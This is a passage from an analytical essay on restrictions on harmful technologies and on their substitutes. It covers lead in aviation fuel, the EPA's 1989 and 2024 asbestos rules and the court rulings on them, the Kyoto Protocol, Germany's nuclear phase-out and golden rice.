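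Those forecasts covered the whole move to unleaded petrol, while the EPA's $608 million covered one year of the last cuts, so the totals are not comparable and the cost per gallon is a fairer test. Cutting lead from 1.1 grams to 0.1 removes one gram from each leaded gallon. Refiners reportedly paid 2 to 5 cents a gram for credits once banking began, which suggests a cost of at most a few cents a gallon. The evidence on credit prices is anecdotal because the EPA never collected full data, but the agency's 1999 guide gives a similar figure for replacing lead, 0.5 to 2 cents a litre, or roughly 2 to 8 cents a gallon.

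### MTBE in groundwater

One of the substitutes, MTBE, leaked from underground storage tanks into groundwater, and some of it reached drinking water. In March 1999 California's governor ordered refiners to phase it out. Sixteen other states had adopted limits or phase-outs by the time of a 2003 Congressional Research Service review.

Lead's removal only partly explains the widespread use of MTBE. MTBE was introduced as an anti-knock additive in 1979, according to CLU-IN, an EPA website about contaminated land. It became widely used later, after a 1990 law led to a requirement for extra oxygen in the petrol sold in the smoggiest areas. Refiners could have met that rule with ethanol, but most chose MTBE. When Congress dropped the requirement in 2005, refiners switched to ethanol, according to EPA's *Gasoline* web page.

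Giving up MTBE was costly for companies that had built plants to make it. The chemical had once traded at up to twice the price of premium petrol, according to ICIS's *A very short history of MTBE in the US* (2006). Refiners still didn't go back to lead, because MTBE was only one of several partial substitutes for it as a source of octane.

### Other countries

Lead from exhausts settles mostly near the road, so a country that bans leaded petrol gets most of the benefit whatever its neighbours do. The free-riding problem that Barrett describes in treaties therefore hardly arises. Even so, Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021, 25 years after the American ban.

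The EPA's guide attributes much of the delay to uncertainty. Officials in many countries did not know what the alternatives would cost or how they would affect refineries and older cars. Some people believed that older engines needed lead, or that only cars with converters could use unleaded petrol. The guide says that organisations with an interest in selling leaded petrol sometimes spread such myths. The substitute was cheap and had a long record by then, but governments still had to be sure of that and help their refineries change over.

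### Aviation fuel

Small aeroplanes with piston engines still burn leaded petrol. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air-safety regulator, estimates that 175,000 such aircraft are active in the United States. They used about 180 million gallons of the standard fuel, called 100LL, in 2023. Lower-octane unleaded fuels suit most low-performance engines but not high-performance ones.

Even pilots who could use these fuels have little reason to buy them. One such fuel, UL94, averaged $7.87 a gallon at self-service pumps in October 2026, against $6.82 for 100LL, according to AVweb's *Avgas Prices Rise for Fourth Straight Month*. One San Diego airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years but only about 24 gallons of UL94, according to AVweb's *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales*.

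The FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) concludes that an unleaded fuel that works in every aircraft without changes is "not feasible", though pilots had hoped for one for years. Three high-octane candidates remain. The FAA approved one of them, G100UL, for all spark-ignition aeroplane engines in 2022, but has not yet approved it for helicopters. *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*, from the pilots' association AOPA, explains that almost every aircraft will need new labels and paperwork, and that some may need new pistons or even a new engine. None of the three producers supports mixing its fuel with a rival's, according to AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*, so airports may need separate tanks. Only 212 American airports sell any unleaded aviation fuel.

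Legal pressure to switch has also been weaker than it was for cars. The EPA formally found that lead from aircraft endangers public health only in 2023. In 2024 Congress set a goal of ending leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. It also barred airports from restricting 100LL until then, unless a replacement meets set criteria. Unlike an essential-use exemption, which would cover only aircraft with no alternative, this protection also covers aircraft that could already switch.

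The lead additive may run out before the deadline to stop using it. One company supplies the American market, and it has indicated that it will eventually stop. The FAA warns that the only other sources could leave the country dependent on suppliers such as China. In late 2027, it plans to publish a detailed schedule for the national switch.

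## Asbestos: a ban that failed in court, partly over substitutes

In 1989 the EPA tried to ban almost all products containing asbestos, a mineral fibre that resists fire and most solvents. When the agency restricted lead in petrol, refiners already used several other sources of octane, but for some asbestos products it could only predict that a substitute would appear. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The ruling deals at length with what a regulator may assume about substitutes.

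Manufacturers put asbestos in brake linings, insulation, cement pipe, roofing and fireproof clothing. People who breathe in the dust can develop lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs) or asbestosis (scarring of the lungs).

### The 1989 ban

The EPA acted under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a 1976 law that lets it restrict chemicals posing an "unreasonable risk". In 1979 it announced that it was considering rules on asbestos. It reviewed more than a hundred studies and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. The final rule, issued in 1989, assigned each product to one of three stages of the ban, based on how toxic the EPA judged the product and how soon it expected adequate substitutes.

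| Stage | Production and import end | Main products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | August 1990 | Floor materials, clothing, roofing felt, flat and corrugated sheets, pipeline wrap, any new use |
| 2 | August 1993 | Most brakes and some other car parts |
| 3 | August 1996 | Replacement brakes, cement pipe and shingles, coatings |

The ban reached replacement brakes last because carmakers had designed older cars' braking systems around asbestos. New cars were easier to switch, and nearly all of them already had asbestos-free disc brakes. The EPA left a few uses out of the ban, such as rocket engines and battery separators, because it had no evidence of cost-effective substitutes. Companies in other industries could apply for a temporary exemption if no substitute was available in time.

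The EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved further in the future. The ban would cost $450 million to $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes. The agency assumed that this price would fall by 1 per cent a year, or about 12 per cent over the 13 years, as producers grew and gained experience, but never below the price of asbestos.

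On these figures, the whole ban would have cost about $3 million to $5.4 million for each of the 148 lives saved, but the cost per life varied greatly between products.

| Product | Lives saved | Cost ($ million) | Cost per life ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Cement pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
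| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |

Banning these five product groups would have saved about 39 lives and cost $408 million to $710 million. Banning brakes and similar products alone would have saved more than 102 lives and, by subtraction, cost at most about $90 million. That is roughly 70 per cent of the lives the full ban would have saved, for about a tenth of its cost.

### Why the court overturned it

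The law at the time required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection, from a list that ran from an outright ban down to warning labels and public notices. The EPA had compared only two situations, one with no further rules under that law and one with no asbestos production. It considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. It rejected milder rules because, it said, no other agency could cover a product from the factory to its repair and disposal, and any exposure carried some risk. The judges said that Congress had not required zero risk, and that the EPA had to work out the costs and benefits of the milder measures before rejecting them.

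This omission also inflated the estimated benefits. The companies that sued argued that stricter workplace controls could cut exposure from brakes by as much as 90 per cent. If they were right, and deaths fell in line with exposure, a ban on asbestos brakes would have saved about 10 more lives than the controls, rather than the estimated 102.

The judges also objected to how the EPA had counted the lives saved. It stopped its calculations at the year 2000, treated every life saved after that as an "unquantified benefit", and used those lives to defend costs that looked far too high. A 20-year-old starting work at the time would have been at risk for more than 30 years after 2000. The judges accepted that unquantified benefits could tip the balance in a close case, but the pipe ban, at $43 million to $76 million per life saved, was not a close case. They added that toothpicks would kill more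 than twice as many Americans over the same 13 years as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

For some products, much of the estimated benefit came from a method that the EPA adopted only after its public hearings had closed. The agency had too little data on workers' exposure to these products, so it used figures from similar jobs. Without those figures, the estimated number of lives saved by banning gaskets fell from 32 to fewer than 7.

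### Substitutes that might also kill

The most likely replacements for asbestos pipe were PVC plastic and ductile iron. The EPA conceded that making either might cause about as much cancer as making asbestos pipe, but it did not assess the risk in detail. It argued that people should not have to wait for protection from a known danger while scientists measured the risks of every replacement. The judges disagreed, writing that "a death is a death" whichever product causes it.

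The judges supported this with the EPA's own estimate, from separate proceedings, that PVC plants might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year. The pipe ban would have saved about three lives in 13 years. The comparison is unfair to the ban because the 20 deaths were for all PVC production, not just the extra PVC needed to replace asbestos pipe. Stricter controls might also have cut the 20 deaths to one. The EPA could have made this argument with numbers, and the judges faulted it for not trying.

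Brakes raised a different concern, road safety. A study the EPA commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers concluded that many replacements for asbestos brakes would not be available soon and might or might not be safe. One of its authors testified that replacing asbestos brakes would cause more deaths from skidding than it would prevent from asbestos disease. The study itself did not go that far and called for more research. The EPA answered that the federal road-safety agency would soon regulate asbestos-free brakes. This did not satisfy the judges, because the problem might come from fitting new materials to old braking systems, which a safety standard would not fix.

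The judges required the EPA to respond only when someone produced credible evidence that a likely substitute was dangerous, not to test every possible substitute. This still gives opponents of a ban an incentive to produce such evidence, though the judges noted that the EPA could disregard attempts to use it for delay.

### Could the EPA assume that substitutes would appear?

The EPA argued that banning products with no substitute would lead companies to develop cheap and adequate substitutes. If they failed, an exemption would let them keep using asbestos as if there had been no ban. On this reasoning, banning a product that has no substitute costs no more than banning one that has a substitute.

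The Fifth Circuit agreed in general that "a product ban can lead to great innovation" and that regulators may require technology nobody has yet developed. But it rejected the EPA's reliance on exemptions. A company would have to prove that it deserved one, and the EPA had said it would grant them only "in very limited circumstances". The company would therefore bear the risk that no substitute appeared. The judges concluded that the EPA could ban products without substitutes but needed a stronger case than it would for products with them.

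They were right about the exemption. A factory owner deciding in 1993 whether to close a production line is not much helped by an exemption that might be granted in 1996. The ozone treaty's essential-use exemptions are also hard to get, but members grant them for uses that meet a published test.

The first step of the argument is harder to judge, because in 1989 the EPA had little evidence for it. Nobody had yet measured how much research the ozone treaty prompted, as Dugoua later did. The agency was also inconsistent. It exempted rocket engines because, without evidence of a substitute, it estimated that a ban would be very costly, but for other products that also lacked such evidence, it assumed that a substitute would be developed.

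The judges were willing to rely on forecasts about substitutes that existed or were nearly ready, which gives some idea of what evidence would have been enough. They thought a ban on asbestos in the brakes of new vehicles "appears reasonable", although it would still have failed because the EPA had not examined milder rules. Most manufacturers had already switched, and the engineers' study forecast that most new cars could do without asbestos by 1991 and most light trucks by 1992. The judges also accepted the assumed 1 per cent annual fall in the price of substitutes.

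That standard would have been hard to meet for many uses of CFCs in 1987. But the judges asked for the stronger case only when the EPA wanted to ban a product "as opposed to" regulating it. A gradual limit on asbestos, like the first ozone agreement's limit on CFCs, would have been easier to defend than a ban and might have given companies much the same reason to look for substitutes.

### Rothschild's account of the failure

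Many EPA officials and environmental groups blamed the law, arguing that if ten years of work and a 45,000-page record could not satisfy a court, no ban ever would. In *Unreasonable Risk*, the legal scholar Rothschild (2023) uses archival documents, many of them never seen outside the EPA, to argue that the ban failed for two other reasons. The agency refused to count and put a price on many of the benefits, and it had a long dispute with the White House's Office of Management and Budget over whether the EPA or the workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, should deal with asbestos. She argues that the requirement to weigh costs against benefits did not doom the ban, because the EPA could have used information it already had to show that the benefits exceeded the costs.

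Her account fits the pipe ban well, since the EPA had left out every life saved after 2000, but it fits the brake ban less well. The EPA's figures already favoured a ban on asbestos brakes, and the judges said they might have upheld it if the dispute had been only about the numbers. They objected that the agency had not studied milder rules or the safety of the substitutes, and a fuller count of asbestos deaths would not have addressed either objection.

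The number of lives at stake in the 1989 rule looks small compared with the total number of asbestos deaths. Rothschild cites a recent estimate that asbestos kills more than 40,000 Americans a year. Most of them presumably inhaled it decades ago, often from products already installed, so a ban on new products could not have saved them.

### After the ruling

The EPA did not reissue the ban, and for the next quarter century it did not try to ban any other existing chemical under the same section of the law. Part of the 1989 rule survived. The judges let the agency ban new uses of asbestos and products that American companies had already stopped making, reasoning that such products might otherwise return.

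American use of asbestos fell anyway. By the time the EPA tried again, chlorine makers were the only industry still importing the raw fibre, according to *EPA's 2024 Asbestos Ban Paused As Fifth Circuit Grants Abeyance*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq. About 70 other countries had banned asbestos, so substitutes must have been at least tolerable for most uses.

This supports the EPA's optimism about substitutes, but it doesn't show whether a ban was needed to produce them. Manufacturers had known since 1979 that the EPA was considering rules and since 1986 that it was proposing a ban, and OSHA had cut the permitted level of fibres in workplace air from 12 per cubic centimetre in 1971 to 0.2. Some of the switching may have been a response to those pressures.

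Congress rewrote the law in 2016 and removed the words "least burdensome". The EPA must now ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, but it must still consider cost and feasible alternatives when choosing a restriction. Removing cost from the judgement of risk was the Democrats' main aim, and in return they accepted broader federal power to override state chemical laws. The industry wanted that power because states had passed more than 1,100 such laws. Rothschild considers this a bad bargain because cost-benefit analysis had not caused the failure that Democrats were trying to fix.

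### The 2024 asbestos rule

In March 2024 the EPA banned uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still used in the United States. Chlorine makers use it in diaphragms, which separate the products of the electrical process that makes chlorine. The rule gave them years to convert their plants. A group of former EPA officials says that safer alternatives already exist for chlorine plants, which need time and money to install them. The delay in 1989 was different because the EPA was waiting for some substitutes to be invented.

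Industry associations argued that the EPA should have set workplace exposure limits instead, much as manufacturers had argued against the first ban. Unions and health groups challenged the rule for being too weak. On 16 June 2025, under a new administration, the EPA asked the court to suspend the case while the agency reconsidered parts of the rule, which it said could take up to 30 months. It withdrew the request three weeks later. Mondaq's *EPA Withdraws Motion To Hold Asbestos Case In Abeyance* reports that the agency no longer planned to rewrite the rule and would explore whether guidance could clarify the protections for workers.

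Meanwhile the Fifth Circuit was considering another EPA rule, which banned 40 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent common in paint strippers, and set strict workplace conditions for 13 others. The court threw out the rule on 15 September 2026. The National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* calls the decision the first substantive reading of these provisions by a federal court since the 2016 changes.

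The judges held that the EPA must assess the risk of each use separately and account for protective equipment where the evidence shows that workers wear it. According to the National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval*, the EPA had justified its bans by assuming that companies could not meet stricter exposure limits. The judges wanted substantial evidence that a ban was necessary to remove an unreasonable risk. They also faulted the agency for not meaningfully assessing feasible alternatives, according to the same article. Although Congress had dropped the "least burdensome" test, the EPA lost for reasons much like those of 1991.

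On 19 November 2026, a panel of the same court dismissed all the challenges to the asbestos rule because none of the challengers had shown standing, meaning that the rule harmed it or its members in a specific way. The trade associations had treated the harm as obvious and filed supporting statements only after the oral argument, which was too late. The rule remains in force, but the National Law Review points out that the judges did not decide whether the EPA had the authority to issue it and declined to say how the methylene chloride ruling would affect future challenges.

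## Fossil fuels and the Kyoto Protocol: a restriction refused for its cost

Refiners replaced the lead additive in petrol for a few cents a gallon, but replacing petrol itself, coal or natural gas would have been far harder. In the 1990s these fossil fuels moved almost all vehicles, ships and aircraft, heated most buildings and furnaces, and generated most of the world's electricity. Burning them releases carbon dioxide, the main cause of climate change. Dams and nuclear reactors could replace some power stations, but solar power cost several times as much as coal power, and hardly anyone sold electric cars.

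In December 1997 governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, which required industrialised countries to bring their greenhouse gas emissions about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. The target for the United States was 7 per cent below. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) puts US emissions in 2004 at 15.8 per cent above the 1990 level, so meeting the target from there would have required a cut of about a fifth. Almost all of the country's carbon dioxide came from fossil fuels, and emissions from transport were growing fastest. Americans had halved their purchases of aerosol sprays within a few years of the first warnings about ozone, because they could easily do without the sprays. They could not give up driving or heating as easily, and polls found that large majorities opposed higher taxes on petrol and electricity.

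### The American refusal

Five months before the Kyoto meeting, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) advised against signing any agreement that limited industrialised countries' emissions unless developing countries accepted limits "within the same compliance period". It also advised against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate passed it 95 to 0, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). The resolution was not binding, but the United States cannot ratify a treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present.

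The Montreal Protocol would have failed the first condition, since it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, yet the Senate had approved it unanimously. Senators therefore accepted easier terms for poorer countries when the treaty was cheap. They were less willing to do so for fossil fuels, because developing countries' emissions were rising quickly and they expected American industry to lose trade to those countries.

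The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and Congress barred the EPA from spending money to carry it out. President Bush opposed the treaty in a letter of 13 March 2001, writing that it exempted 80 per cent of the world and would seriously harm the economy (White House, *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig*, 2001). He also rejected mandatory cuts in carbon dioxide from power plants (AIP, *President Bush's Letter on the Regulation of Carbon Dioxide*, 2001).

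Two weeks later Bush announced that the United States would not implement the treaty. One of his reasons was "the lack of commercially available technologies for removing and storing carbon dioxide", as quoted in Coon (2001), *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation. In the earlier letter he had been "very optimistic" that such technologies would come (Bush, 2001, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). DuPont had restarted its research on CFC substitutes when it expected limits, but Bush proposed to wait for the technology without imposing limits.

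Even the resolution's sponsor, Robert Byrd of the coal-mining state of West Virginia, had urged Bush to keep negotiating. In August 2001, after 178 countries had agreed in Bonn on how to put the treaty into practice, he said in *U.S. Participation in Global Climate Change Response* (Byrd, 2001) that he was disappointed that the United States had stayed on the sidelines.

### Sunstein's comparison

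Sunstein compared estimates of the two treaties' effects on the United States. The ozone figures, in billions of 1985 dollars, are the EPA estimates that Barrett also cites. He compiled the Kyoto figures, in billions of 1990 dollars, from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| | Montreal, all members comply | Montreal, US acts alone | Kyoto, all members comply | Kyoto, US acts alone |
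| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits to the US | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs to the US | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

On these figures, Kyoto would have cost the United States about 15 times as much as Montreal and given it about one three-hundredth of the benefit. The benefits were small partly because the treaty would have lowered temperatures in 2100 by only 0.03 degrees Celsius. It left out developing countries, did nothing about gases already in the air, and would have cut industrialised countries' emissions to only slightly below 1990 levels.

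The cost depended heavily on emissions trading, in which a country that finds cuts expensive pays another to make them, much as American refineries traded lead credits. The $325 billion estimate is for trading among industrialised countries. Without trading, the treaty would have cost the United States $852 billion, and with worldwide trading, $91 billion. Worldwide trading would also have lowered the world's total cost to $59 billion, against estimated benefits of $96 billion. If the benefits stayed the same, the world would have gained from that version of the treaty, but the United States would still have lost $79 billion.

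Other estimates varied widely. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration projected that the average family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year by 2010. An industry-funded study estimated a cost of $2,700 per household and the loss of 2.4 million jobs. Sunstein considers these figures "wildly inflated", but they received a great deal of publicity.

### From the figures to the policy

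Sunstein argues that American policy on both treaties followed from what officials and legislators thought the country would gain and lose. He has direct evidence of this for ozone. In 1987 the EPA wanted strict limits, while the White House budget office doubted them. A study by President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the dispute by finding that preventing skin-cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost.

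He offers nothing so specific for Kyoto, but he thinks senators shared a rough sense that the treaty would cost a great deal and achieve little without China and India. Party loyalty does not explain the pattern, since a Republican president supported the ozone treaty and no Democratic senator voted against the 1997 resolution.

Britain, by contrast, led the opposition to limits on CFCs in the 1980s. CFCs were an important export, and the government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. By 1990 the company, like DuPont, had seen that it could make money from substitutes. Britain then became a leading supporter of action on climate change, but meeting its Kyoto target required little. By 1997 its emissions were already 5 per cent below the 1990 level, largely because power companies had been replacing coal with cheaper natural gas. So neither country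 was simply more willing than the other to make sacrifices for the environment.

Joining Kyoto also did not show that a country would bear its costs. Canada had promised a 6 per cent cut, but by 2003 its emissions had risen by 24 per cent, though it still had years to meet its target. Emissions in the United States, which had refused to take part, had risen by 13 per cent.

California's climate policy is hard to reconcile with Sunstein's account. In 2006 the state passed a law to return its emissions to the 1990 level by 2020, although its cuts alone would have no noticeable effect on the climate. Sunstein suggests that voters had moral reasons, that the governor expected to benefit at the next election, and that Californians may have hoped to prompt new technology and action elsewhere. These explanations are plausible, but if they are right, a government can accept a restriction whose direct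 costs exceed its direct benefits.

### Objections to the comparison

Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who was a US government official for most of the 1990s, argues in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008) that Sunstein understates how much the two problems differ. Many more activities cause climate change, and scientists were far less certain about its effects, including the risk of sudden changes such as the shutdown of the Gulf Stream. This supports Sunstein's conclusion that limits on fossil fuels were harder to agree on, but it weakens his table, because an estimate of $12 billion means little if nobody can say how likely the worst outcomes are or put a price on them.

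Magraw also objects to judging Kyoto by itself. Developing countries refused to accept limits until rich countries showed they would cut their own emissions, so part of the treaty's value lay in the agreements that might follow. Sunstein acknowledges this possibility but leaves it out of his figures. Later agreements can matter a lot, since members of the ozone treaty eventually agreed to cuts twice as large as their first ones.

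His third objection is that, from what he saw inside the government, no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong role in American climate policy. He points instead to Congresses hostile to regulation, Bush's distrust of international law, and the administration's ties to the oil industry. The Senate was also reluctant to approve any environmental treaty, and had not approved even the Law of the Sea convention, which industry, environmental groups and the security establishment all supported.

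That example is a difficulty for Sunstein, because the cost of the treaty cannot explain the refusal. The influence of oil and coal companies fits his account better. Those companies would have borne a large share of the cost, so they had reason to resist the treaty whatever it cost the country as a whole. Hostility within the Bush administration cannot explain a unanimous vote in 1997, before Bush took office.

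In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), Peter Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, and his colleague Terry Dinan accept that perceived costs and benefits matter but doubt Sunstein's remedies. Sunstein had proposed bringing China into the treaty by giving it generous emission rights that it could sell. Orszag and Dinan reply that this would move income from the United States to China, making the treaty more attractive to China but less attractive to the United States. They add that worldwide trading would depend on every member's honesty, because a country that monitored its companies poorly could sell rights to emissions it had not cut.

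They think concern about catastrophe is a better reason for the United States to act. The usual estimates put American losses from 2.5 degrees of warming at only 0.45 per cent of national income, but Nordhaus and Boyer thought a climate catastrophe could cost the country about 22 per cent. In an economy of $10 trillion, roughly the size of America's at the time, that is $2.2 trillion a year. Cutting the chance of such a loss by one percentage point would be worth about $22 billion a year once the danger arrived. This argument favours a much stronger treaty than Kyoto, whose 0.03-degree effect on warming would hardly change the odds of catastrophe.

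### Cheap substitutes since 2010

Good substitutes for many uses of fossil fuels have since become available. Between 2010 and 2024 the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent, to roughly 4 cents a kilowatt-hour, and the cost from new onshore wind farms fell by about 70 per cent. Battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and little more than a tenth of that by the mid-2020s. Government subsidies paid for much of the early growth in production, and manufacturers cut costs as they made more.

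Fossil fuel use still grew. Global carbon dioxide emissions from these fuels rose from about 33 billion tonnes in 2010 to more than 37 billion in 2024, when coal use reached a record. Fossil fuels continued to supply about four-fifths of the world's energy.

When demand is growing, a cheap substitute can add to an old technology instead of replacing it. Suppose a country uses 100 units of electricity, 80 from coal and 20 from clean sources. Ten years later, clean supply has tripled to 60 units, but the country uses 150. Coal now supplies 90 units, so the country burns more of it than before, even though its share has fallen from 80 to 60 per cent.

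Existing power stations also have an advantage over new ones. If electricity from a new coal plant costs 7 cents a unit, 4 for building the plant and 3 for running it, solar power at 5 cents is cheaper for anyone building a new plant. But the owner of an existing coal plant has already spent the 4 cents and will keep running it until solar power costs less than 3. Solar panels also produce the most at midday, so each new one adds less value than the last unless someone pays for storage. Cheaper electricity does little to replace fossil fuels in steelmaking or aviation until someone builds furnaces and aircraft that can run on it.

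When drivers in one country switch to electric cars, the price of oil falls slightly and people elsewhere buy more of it. The Montreal Protocol limited this kind of leakage for CFCs, but no treaty does so for oil.

When demand is flat, a substitute can replace the old technology even without a restriction. American power companies now burn less than half as much coal as in 2010, although no national limit on carbon dioxide required it. Demand for electricity barely grew in the 2010s, and cheap natural gas, followed by wind and solar power, took coal's place. Gas is also a fossil fuel, so the change cut emissions by less than a switch to wind and solar alone would have.

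### American and Chinese commitments

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries, including developing ones, set their own targets. This partly met the Senate's first condition, and clean energy was becoming cheaper. The United States nevertheless left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention on which both Kyoto and Paris rest. A 2025 law ended the tax credits for wind and solar power early.

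China, which refused any limit at Kyoto, promised in September 2025 to bring its greenhouse gas emissions 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035. This was its first promise of an absolute cut. The cut is modest, and Chinese companies are still building coal plants.

Cheaper substitutes seem to have changed the politics most where they also brought profits. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries and imports most of its oil, so it gains when other countries switch from fossil fuels, as DuPont gained when countries gave up CFCs. The United States has become the largest producer of oil and gas since Bush rejected Kyoto, so its producers now have more to lose, even though its households could replace these fuels more cheaply than in 2001.

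## German nuclear power and golden rice: large benefits given up

The United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol because restricting fossil fuels looked too expensive. But governments sometimes restrict a technology even when that means giving up large benefits. Germany closed nuclear reactors that were working well, and courts and regulators have kept golden rice, which could prevent blindness in children, out of almost all farmers' fields.

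### Germany's reactors

Before 2011 nuclear reactors supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity. Protests against them began in the 1970s and grew after 1986, when fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached much of the country. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to close the existing ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the lives of the newest reactors into the 2030s. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan on 11 March 2011, about 250,000 Germans protested, and the government shut down eight of the country's 17 reactors. By May it had restored the 2022 deadline. The eight never reopened, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023.

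The effect of the closures depends on which power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. To estimate this, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from German power stations. The model predicts each fossil-fuel plant's hourly output from electricity demand, the weather, the plant's running costs and the availability of other plants. They applied it to 2010–2017 twice, first with actual demand. The second time, they assumed that the closed reactors would have run at 80 per cent of capacity on average and subtracted that output from demand. The difference between the two results is the estimated effect of the closures. On data not used in training, the model explained 61 per cent of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93 per cent of the variation in their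 yearly averages.

| Source of electricity | Average change per year (terawatt-hours) |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | +28.5 |
| Net imports | +10.2 |
| Natural gas | +8.3 |

Reactors cost little to run, so they had been running most of the time. When they closed, plants with spare capacity and higher running costs had to replace their output, and most of those plants burned hard coal.

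Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to Germany at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution from fossil fuels. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year, which implies a value of roughly $8 million per death. The total therefore depends heavily on the estimated number of deaths and the value placed on each.

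In the published version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) give a much lower estimate of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or about $3.4 billion to $9 billion at 2017 exchange rates. Most of the cost still comes from deaths, and they still conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

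It is uncertain how much wind and solar power Germany built because of the closures. After the 2011 decision it raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 per cent, which meant roughly 30 terawatt-hours more a year by 2017. If Germany would not have built that capacity otherwise, clean power had replaced more than half of the lost nuclear output by 2017. Jarvis and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, since earlier studies assumed no such effect. German coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, but Germany would have burned less coal if it had had both the new renewables and the old reactors.

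Unlike the chemicals that replaced CFCs, coal did more damage than the technology it replaced. The closures reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of radioactive waste. In 2005 a group of UN agencies estimated that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 people. The closed reactors would have had to cause an accident that deadly about every four years to match 1,100 pollution deaths a year, or about every 15 years if pollution killed only a quarter as many people. Evacuations and abandoned land add to the harm of an accident, but the world's reactors have had only two accidents of the highest severity since the 1950s.

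### Golden rice in the Philippines

Vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within 12 months, according to World Health Organization data in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. The body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, which rice plants produce in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999 the scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer had a prototype with added genes that produced beta-carotene in the grain too, which turned the rice yellow. They donated the technology for humanitarian use.

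Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States assessed golden rice as safe to eat in 2018, according to PhilRice, the Philippine government's rice research institute. The Philippines approved it as food in 2019 and in July 2021 became the first country to approve it for commercial planting. Farmers at 17 sites harvested more than 100 tons in 2022. PhilRice wanted golden rice to make up a tenth of national rice production and supply every household at risk of vitamin A deficiency, according to *From potential to progress* (2023), published by the Genetic Literacy Project, a site that favours genetically modified crops.

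In October 2022 the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others asked the Philippine Supreme Court to stop the planting of golden rice. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked its permit, along with the one for Bt eggplant, which carries a bacterial gene that protects it from an insect. The judges cited "conflicting scientific views" and barred commercial planting until government agencies submitted proof of safety. An August 2024 ruling kept the ban on both crops because there was no "full scientific certainty" about their impact, according to the Inquirer. PhilRice appealed, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the ban was still in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

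Philippine regulators are still willing to approve GM rice. In April 2026 they approved another variety for planting, with extra iron and zinc, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotech crops. MASIPAG wants that approval suspended too.

### The life-years lost in India

India has not approved golden rice, and by 2024 it had not allowed farmers to grow any GM food crop. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated the harm from the delay between 2002 and 2012 in disability-adjusted life-years, which measure healthy life lost to illness and early death. India was losing about 2.3 million of these a year to vitamin A deficiency. In the paper's pessimistic scenario, golden rice would have saved about 204,000 a year, or 9 per cent. That comes to 2 million over ten years, or 1.4 million with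 less weight given to later years.

They then asked how much harm the Indian government must have feared to withhold approval. They valued each life-year at only $500, which made golden rice worth $2.8 billion to India over all future years, against about $20 million for publicity and seed maintenance. If the government expected to learn in about ten years whether its fears were justified, and thought the odds were even, waiting would be worth about $1.1 billion, because there was half a chance of getting the benefits later. Approving at once would be worth $2.8 billion minus the feared harm, so waiting is better only if that harm is more than $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year over the decade. The feared harm includes anything that made approval unattractive to officials, such as protests and lost votes.

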